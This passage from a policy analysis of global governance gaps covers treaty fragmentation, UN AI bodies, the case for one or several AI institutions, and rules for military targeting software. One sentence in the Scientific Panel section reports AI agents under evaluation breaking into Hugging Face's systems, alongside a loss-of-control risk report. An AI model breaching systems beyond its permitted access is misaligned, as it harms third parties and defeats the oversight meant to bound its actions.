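The Rotterdam Convention lists chemicals by consensus, and white asbestos, which causes cancer, has been waiting far longer than mercury. By 2011 the scientific committee had recommended listing it, but Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam objected, Insurance Journal (2011) reported. Canada later changed sides, but the listing failed again in 2025. A listing would only give the importing country the right to be told and to refuse, not ban the trade. After fifteen years of joint administration, a single country can still block a listing.

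The joint secretariat also has no authority over treaties outside the group. One such treaty is the International Maritime Organization's Hong Kong Convention, which sets rules for yards that scrap old ships. The Basel Convention may treat the same ships as hazardous waste. When the Basel parties discussed the Hong Kong Convention in 2025, the shipowners' association BIMCO urged them to clarify the law because a ship that followed one convention could breach the other, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Bangladesh, which has a large shipbreaking industry, suggested that the Hong Kong rules gave weaker protection and raised concerns about loopholes.

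### Reading treaties together

Lawyers have tools for conflicts such as the one over ships. The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) sets them out, drawing mainly on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how treaties work. The Commission's first principle is harmonisation, which means that when several rules bear on one issue, a court should read them as compatible as far as possible.

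When rules conflict, a more specific rule generally takes priority over a general one. The International Court of Justice applied this principle in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It held that the right to life still applies in war, but that the law of armed conflict determines whether a particular killing is arbitrary. A later treaty also takes priority over an earlier one on the same subject, though this works well only where the same states have joined both and the treaties belong to the same field.

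A fourth tool, systemic integration, requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account other relevant rules that apply between its parties. WTO judges did something similar in the shrimp and turtles dispute. Membership limits this tool too. A WTO panel refused to consider the Cartagena Protocol because not all WTO members were parties to it.

The dispute over old ships is hard for all four. The Hong Kong Convention is later and more specific than the Basel Convention but belongs to a different field, and a state may have different partners under each. When the partners differ, the International Law Commission recommends negotiation first and advises mutual accommodation. It says that no general rule can decide which treaty the state should breach.

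General international law applies where a specialised treaty does not regulate a matter, or where the specialised regime fails altogether. This supports the governments that regard existing law as sufficient for AI, but general law can fill a gap only if it already has a rule that covers the matter.

General law can even leave people with less protection. The Commission cites *Banković* (2001), a case brought by a survivor of NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade and by relatives of people killed there. The European Court of Human Rights read its own treaty in the light of general principles on jurisdiction, concluded that the victims had not been within the European states' jurisdiction, and rejected the case.

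The Commission also excluded from its study the question of which institution has authority, because it thought the matter "best dealt with by the institutions themselves". A judge can use the Commission's tools to choose between two rules, but the tools cannot give a forum a mandate or create a court where none has jurisdiction. They are also not binding in themselves. According to the United Nations, the Commission took note of 42 conclusions as guidance for legal practice.

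The report describes one way to create a new rule without every party's consent. Some parties to a treaty may agree on stricter rules among themselves if the treaty doesn't forbid it and they respect the other parties' rights and the treaty's purpose. States that want limits on autonomous weapons could do this without leaving the CCW. The new rules would bind only the states that agreed to them, so the membership gap would remain.

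### Conditions that recur in the successes

Six of the attempts in the table reached the third step at least in part. All six had a willing host, either an existing forum whose members eventually wanted the subject or a new one that supporters created for it. A willing host alone was not enough. For example, the London parties took up ocean fertilisation within a year, but their binding rule is still not in force.

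Money or access seems to matter more. The rules on HFCs, diamonds, food safety and influenza all penalised those who stayed out or ignored them, and the HFC amendment also offered developing countries money. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties had no comparable penalty. They still changed behaviour, mainly through public pressure and the example of other armies, but they are also the ones members have begun to leave. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the immediate reason, so the missing penalty may explain only part of the departures.

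Industry support helped where companies could gain from the rule, as some American chemical producers did with HFCs, or feared losing customers without it, as diamond traders did. It was not enough in shipping, where many shipowners wanted a predictable global rule on emissions but the strongest opposition came from oil-exporting governments.

The absence of a veto is the least informative condition. Any rule adopted by consensus has by definition avoided a veto, so the condition helps to predict success only if observers can tell beforehand which objectors will give way. India and the Gulf states gave way on HFCs after they got better terms, but the opponents of listing asbestos still have not. Voting rules reduce the problem but do not remove it, since the IMO's majority still lost two chances to adopt its shipping framework.

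### How far the evidence goes

Six out of fifteen should not be read as a success rate. Fifteen attempts are too few for statistics, and they are in the table because scholars, officials or campaigners had already written about them. Successes and famous failures attract that attention, but a proposal that a chairman quietly dropped leaves little record, and a gap that nobody tried to close leaves none.

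The cases are also related, since several involve the WTO and the same few powerful governments appear in almost all of them. The WTO's tariffs may have helped close gaps that the table attributes to a coordination mechanism. Governments probably used the Security Council where its permanent members already agreed, and a separate treaty where a consensus forum had already failed. A mechanism may therefore look strong because states used it on easier problems. The timings are approximate, since a different starting date would add several years to some cases.

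A better study would follow every proposal on a forum's agenda, including those that failed. The Rotterdam Convention nearly allows this, because its scientific committee publicly recommends chemicals for listing before the parties decide. In 2025 the parties considered ten recommended listings and adopted two. No comparable record exists of the subjects that states have asked international forums to take on, or of how many of those requests failed.

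## Can today's AI forums close the gaps, or would it take a single body?

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, sampled AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. Nobody keeps a list of the AI uses that forums have declined to take on. The report also described a coordination gap within the UN. Many UN bodies deal with some part of AI, but each has a specific mandate and none covers the whole subject.

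The experts proposed several remedies, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to connect the rest. They decided against proposing an international AI agency for the time being, though they thought governments might need one if the risks grew. Governments created the panel and the dialogue in 2025, and other links among the AI forums have also formed. Past successes suggest that such links should have a willing host, put those who stay out at a disadvantage, and use a procedure that one objector cannot block. They are much more useful if they let governments assign an uncovered use to a forum rather than only discuss it.

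### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. The *Preliminary Report* covers seven fields, from the economy to child safety, and warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Governments don't have to act on the Panel's findings, whereas the Rotterdam Convention's parties must take a position when their scientific committee recommends listing a chemical.

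The Panel can choose its own subjects between annual reports. In September it examined an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a phrase close to the military subjects the Panel is not allowed to study. The Panel could still examine how doctors or bank staff check a computer's recommendations, and arms control delegates could use the findings.

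One argument for keeping the Panel's limits is that they help it retain political support. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both scientific freedom and political legitimacy, and decline if they lose the balance. If the Panel told armies what to do, it could quickly lose the support of the governments that insisted on the non-military limit.

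Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. It had more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

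Some participants wanted the Dialogue to address uses that the forums leave out. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include "red lines" against biometric mass surveillance and AI that applies lethal force, among other things. In his opening speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres again called for controls on autonomous weapons, which are outside the Dialogue's mandate. Red lines are not among the four areas of convergence the co-chairs found, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists as AI's promise for development, the divide between rich and poor countries, human rights (especially children's), and the need for cooperation.

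The second session, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, could go a little further. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. The co-chairs are the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. South Korea also sponsors the Assembly's resolution on military AI. Because its diplomats will help lead the civilian talks while steering the military text, they are well placed to notice a use that neither track covers.

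Governments already disagree about how far the Dialogue should go. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a step-by-step roadmap anchored in the UN. But when Russia's draft on civilian AI reached a vote in November, Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft tried to influence the Compact review before substantive discussions had begun, according to EconoTimes. Mexico voted for the draft but asked others to respect the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to attend the second session. Tanner and colleagues' summary of a July discussion notes participants' point that the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more meeting.

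### Links among agencies, laboratories and the two largest powers

UN agencies coordinate their AI work through an Inter-Agency Working Group led by the ITU and UNESCO. The 2025 resolution mentions the group once, asking the Secretary-General to draw on it to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates". The group's officials can avoid duplicating one another's projects. They cannot take up a subject that no agency's members have authorised, but they could record it. Cihon and colleagues suggested in 2020 that either the UN board to which the group reports or the OECD's AI observatory should regularly review how AI forums interact, including whether they fill governance gaps on their own initiative. The resolution did not ask the group to conduct such a review.

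The UN Human Rights Council can examine any use of AI, including military uses. In 2022 it requested a study on military technology, which was due at its September 2025 session. It can also appoint investigators, as it did for the war in Iran. They can find that a strike broke the law, but the Council cannot write a binding rule for armies or require the CCW to write one. The United States has withdrawn from the Council, which weakens the Council's influence over the army that uses Maven.

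Standards bodies can take on new work more easily. In the International Organization for Standardization, a committee can start a project if two-thirds of the voting participating members approve it and enough of them supply experts, so no country has a veto. European standards bodies approved their first standard under the EU AI Act in 2026, and companies have a reason to follow it because doing so will make it easier to comply with the Act. The EU postponed the Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months, partly because the standards were late. A standards committee could also write a specification for recording how software chose a target, but armies would not have to adopt it.

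Ten governments, counting the EU as one, formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. The institutes test what advanced models can do, but they have not been asked to check how armies or intelligence services use them. The American institute has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. These agreements give it access that most regulators lack, but they are voluntary. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the US government up to 30 days of access before release, rules out any mandatory licence, and leaves the institute's parent agency with only a consultative role.

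Talks between the United States and China involve the fewest countries and may have the most influence. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

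If the Treasury secretary's account is right, the agreement covers decision-support systems, which the CCW talks leave out. But an officer who approves each recommendation after ten seconds counts as taking part in the decision, so almost any army that uses such software already complies. The refrigerant case suggests that the two presidents could make better use of the bilateral talks by agreeing to support one forum for targeting software, as Barack Obama and Xi Jinping did for HFCs.

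| Link | Can it assign an uncovered use to a forum? | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | No; it publishes evidence without recommending policy | Authority over military AI; any duty on governments to respond |
| Global Dialogue | No; the 2027 co-chairs can propose civilian priorities | Power to decide; a cost for ignoring it |
| Inter-Agency Working Group | No; agencies can divide work only within their mandates | Members' permission to take on new subjects |
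| Human Rights Council | No; it can investigate any use and make recommendations | Binding powers; the United States |
| Standards committees | Not to other forums, but they can accept technical work themselves by vote | Any means of making armies comply |
| Safety institutes | No; they test models | A role after release; China |
| US–China talks | Not formally, though the two could agree to back one forum | A published text; the other 191 UN members |

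The General Assembly has more power to assign work than any of these links. It can give a subject to one of its own committees or call a conference to negotiate a treaty, and it decides by vote. It can ask the CCW, the WTO or the Council of Europe to act, but it cannot order them to, since they answer to their own members.

### The case for one body

In spring 2023 OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, and Guterres supported the idea. Academics Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith had already called for a single international AI organisation in 2018. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues used the history of other fields to weigh the arguments for and against centralisation, which they treated as a matter of degree.

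The strongest argument that a single body would close gaps is its political power. An organisation with authority over the whole field could tell one of its committees to take up a neglected use of AI. Cihon and colleagues cite the WTO as a central body whose rules influence even neighbouring fields. But they note that the WTO had American support from the start, so its strength may have come from its most powerful member rather than its structure. The American blockade of the WTO's appeal court supports that doubt.

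A single body would also be cheaper to attend, since small countries and campaign groups cannot send AI specialists to every meeting. But governments can save much of this cost by scheduling meetings together, without merging the forums. In July 2026 the Dialogue, the ITU's AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society all met in Geneva in the same week. The three chemicals treaties schedule their meetings in a similar way.

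The main objection to a single body is that creating one would be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The round of talks that created the WTO involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. According to the Scientific Panel's report, the software tasks that AI agents can manage double in size every four to seven months. If that pace held for the 11 years Kyoto took, the tasks would double in size at least 18 times before the treaty applied.

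Supporters of an agency can answer that the slow work of setting it up happens only once. The agency could then update its rules by changing an annex, as the London Protocol's parties did for carbon storage, and this would be faster than negotiating in a dozen separate forums. But Cihon and colleagues warn that a central body may also be brittle. Companies or governments need to capture only one institution, and if it works badly it can block better ones. They think a poorly designed body could be worse than no central body.

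Governments also have to choose between a treaty that asks a lot and one that many states join. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement weakened its legal obligations so that a US president could join without the Senate's consent, and the United States has since left twice. For military AI, Cihon and colleagues mention the alternative of writing separate treaties on matters such as testing, liability and limits on use, so that a powerful state could ratify at least one. But each treaty would have different members, so one country could have a rule on a particular use while its neighbour has none.

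### The case for several bodies

In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), published less than a year after OpenAI's proposal, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick judged that the search for a single institution had faded. They expect several linked institutions to build scientific understanding, set standards, share AI's benefits and protect collective security. They argue that this arrangement suits AI because several efforts can proceed at once, membership can vary by subject, and governments can begin with voluntary agreements while treaties are out of reach.

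They also acknowledge that a regime complex can leave gaps, and that countries may use it to shop for forums or create rival ones. They propose that governments agree on shared principles at the outset. That would help prevent contradictory rules, but it would not make anyone responsible for finding missing ones. Klein and Patrick observe that a regime complex has no "high-level conductor". At the July 2026 discussion, one speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions instead of writing new frameworks. The UN could do this among its own agencies, but it would be harder with the CCW or the G7, whose members never agreed to follow the UN's lead.

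Huw Roberts and colleagues, in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024), recommend strengthening today's weak institutions. They argue that rivalry between states makes a powerful new body unlikely, and that institutions that already work badly would hamper it. This approach is probably the most realistic for civilian AI, where the OECD, UNESCO and the standards bodies can add to their rules gradually. It offers less for autonomous weapons, because strengthening the CCW would require the consent of the states that weakened its mandate in November.

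Some scholars welcome fragmentation, arguing that a range of institutions can try different policies and learn from one another. There are small signs of this in AI. Officials behind the G7's reporting framework for developers have encouraged the use of the OECD's existing categories for AI incidents, and California and New York have coordinated their legal definitions of an incident. Cihon and colleagues accept that institutions can organise themselves this way, but note that trade agreements took decades to coalesce into the WTO. Self-organisation also works best where participants want the same thing. Companies that report incidents benefit from using the same categories, but intelligence agencies gain nothing from common limits on how they search their files.

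The newest organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, could make the division worse. China proposed it in 2025 and expects to base it in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, but no Western state signed and few African ones did. Some participants in the July discussion regarded it as largely symbolic. The United States has meanwhile built Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Several participants feared that the two together would split AI governance into American and Chinese camps. A country that wants a single global body may therefore have to choose between two organisations that each cover only part of the world.

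### Would a central body escape the exclusions?

A central body would have largely the same members as the forums it replaced, and the governments that now insist on excluding defence and national security would do so again. They might push harder for these exclusions, because a strong inspectorate would threaten their armies and intelligence services more than an annual conference does.

The organisations that people propose as models also have such exclusions. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear material, but the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose to offer, and the standard inspection agreement for other countries lets a government withdraw material from inspection for use in a submarine reactor. The International Civil Aviation Organization's founding convention of 1944 covers civil aircraft but not "state aircraft", which include those used in military,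 customs and police services. The same clause in an AI treaty would exclude the army, the border agency and the police force that bought the face-matching drone.

One of the most detailed proposals for a new body has a similar limit, because it covers only civilian AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify whether each country regulates AI adequately. Members would ban imports of products containing AI from countries without a certificate. Similar trade bans helped the agreements on refrigerants and diamonds, and most AI forums have no such penalty.

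The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that international agreements need not exclude the military, since it binds armies and allows inspectors into military sites. Governments accepted this partly because most of them no longer wanted chemical weapons. But armies are now buying more AI, and few governments would open their targeting software to foreign inspectors while rivals improve theirs.

A central body would do more to close gaps that nobody planned. Its members could give it authority over all AI except what they expressly excluded, so its mandate would cover unforeseen uses. It could also decide disputed cases, such as whether a border surveillance system counts as military. No existing body has that job. A civilian body can occasionally even restrain armed forces. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing all 269 people on board, ICAO's members agreed in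 1984 to add an article to their convention requiring states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The article took effect in 1998. An AI body might similarly require developers to test a civilian model again before an army uses it.

The General Assembly could get some of the same benefit by adding a one-sentence residual clause to its civilian and military resolutions. The clause would assign any use that neither track accepts to the First Committee and ask the Secretary-General to list such uses every year. Adding it would require only a vote, and the annual list would supply the missing record of neglected subjects. The clause would create a place for discussion but no binding rules, though a government that wanted to keep a use unregulated would at least have to say so there.

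### A worked example: software that recommends targets

Decision-support systems for targeting are a good test of these mechanisms because at least one forum can already discuss them. The 2024 resolution on military AI from the UN General Assembly mentions "systems that support military operations" as well as weapons. What is missing is a rule. Suppose it had three parts, for planned attacks on buildings and other fixed sites:

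1. The army records the source and date of the information behind each recommended target.
2. A named person checks the target against at least one source that the software did not use.
3. The army keeps a log of the recommendation and the check, and gives it to investigators after a suspected violation.

This rule addresses the old records and excessive trust that Bloomberg's sources described in the Minab case. It does not cover attacks on moving targets or on forces that are already firing, because an army could fairly object that it has no time to check a second source. Planners usually do have time when the target is a building. An army might still object that logs would reveal how its intelligence services work, so investigators might have to see them in confidence.

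| Mechanism | What it would require | Who could start it | Who could block it or stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the CCW talks | A wider mandate, or a protocol on targeting software | Any party | Any party |
| Reinterpreting Additional Protocol I | An understanding that targeting software needs a legal review | Any party, through Switzerland | A majority could refuse to meet; the United States and Israel are not parties |
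| Referring to a standard | A technical standard for logs, which a binding rule then cites | National standards institutes or NATO members | Any ally in NATO; elsewhere armies could ignore it |
| Security Council duty | A resolution binding all states | Any Council member | Each of the five permanent members |
| Catch-all export clause | A licence for unlisted AI products that a buyer will use for targeting | The European Commission, for the EU | The European Parliament or enough EU governments; sellers elsewhere are unaffected |
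| New treaty | A conference outside the CCW, or a vote in the General Assembly | Any group of willing states | Nobody could block it, but the largest armies could stay out |
| Contract as a condition of access | The three duties in software purchases or intelligence-sharing agreements | Any government that buys software or shares intelligence | The seller or the recipient |
| Joint meetings | Shared sessions of the autonomous weapons and military AI talks | South Korea and the Netherlands, informally | Any CCW party, if the meetings were official |

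A waiver would not help, because no existing rule stops a government from limiting its own targeting software. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would be the natural forum for negotiating limits, but its members spent a week in November weakening a mandate on a subject it already covers. They could also argue that software is not a conventional weapon and so falls outside the CCW's mandate.

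Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions looks more promising. Its parties could agree that the weapons reviews it requires extend to targeting software, much as the parties to the chemical weapons ban voted on how to read its police exception. Switzerland must call a meeting on general problems in applying the treaty if any party requests one and a majority approves. Russia and China belong to the Protocol, but might reject an interpretation that a majority adopted over their objections. The reviews would cover only whether an army may lawfully use the software, so states would have to agree on the logs separately.

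The other binding routes would cover only part of the problem. The Security Council might agree to prevent terrorists from getting targeting software, but its permanent members would not limit their own software. The EU could add an export clause that builds on its existing one for military use, which now applies mainly to buyers under an arms embargo. The new clause would cover a general-purpose product that a European company sells for targeting, but not software that an army writes for itself.

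Negotiations on a new treaty could start quickly. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leaders of the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons within a year. They could invite other governments to negotiate, as Canada did on landmines. They could instead use the General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by 154 votes to 3 within a week of Iran, North Korea and Syria blocking consensus on it at a UN conference in March 2013. But the 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted in favour of binding rules on autonomous weapons would not necessarily support the new treaty. Some of them use decision-support software or plan to buy it, and they may see a person's final approval as the safeguard that autonomous weapons lack.

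Contracts would be the easiest mechanism to start, because a single government can change what it buys. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, so some American allies now share a supplier, Palantir, with the US army. If enough of them required dated records and logs, Palantir would probably find it simpler to include these for every customer. The US government could still switch the logs off, and it has discouraged suppliers from setting conditions themselves. According to Tanner and colleagues, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Conditions set by customers would avoid that penalty, since the memorandum concerns what suppliers demand.

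Governments that share intelligence could set conditions too. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped giving the United States information about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it doubted that American strikes on them were lawful. An ally could also refuse to supply target data to an army that keeps no logs. But smaller allies depend on American intelligence more than the United States depends on theirs, so few would risk refusing alone.

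The most practical sequence would start in the General Assembly. In autumn 2027 South Korea and the Netherlands could add a paragraph calling for talks on the three duties to their annual resolution. The United States could vote against the resolution, as it did in 2025, but could not block it. That same year, governments that agree with the duties could write them into their purchasing contracts, which would give the negotiators evidence of what works. A treaty or an understanding under Additional Protocol I could follow once use by enough armies had answered the objection that the procedure is impractical.

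This plan has a willing host and avoids a veto, but its penalty for staying out is weak. An army that ignored the duties might lose some software features or some intelligence from allies, while a country that ignores the refrigerant rules faces a trade ban. Suppliers might support the plan if it replaced many different national requirements, or oppose it if logs exposed their software's mistakes in court. If the plan worked, armies under the duties could produce a log after a disputed strike and would cancel some attacks when the second source disagreed. Investigators could see whether armies produced the logs, but outsiders could see the effect on cancelled attacks only if governments published the figures.
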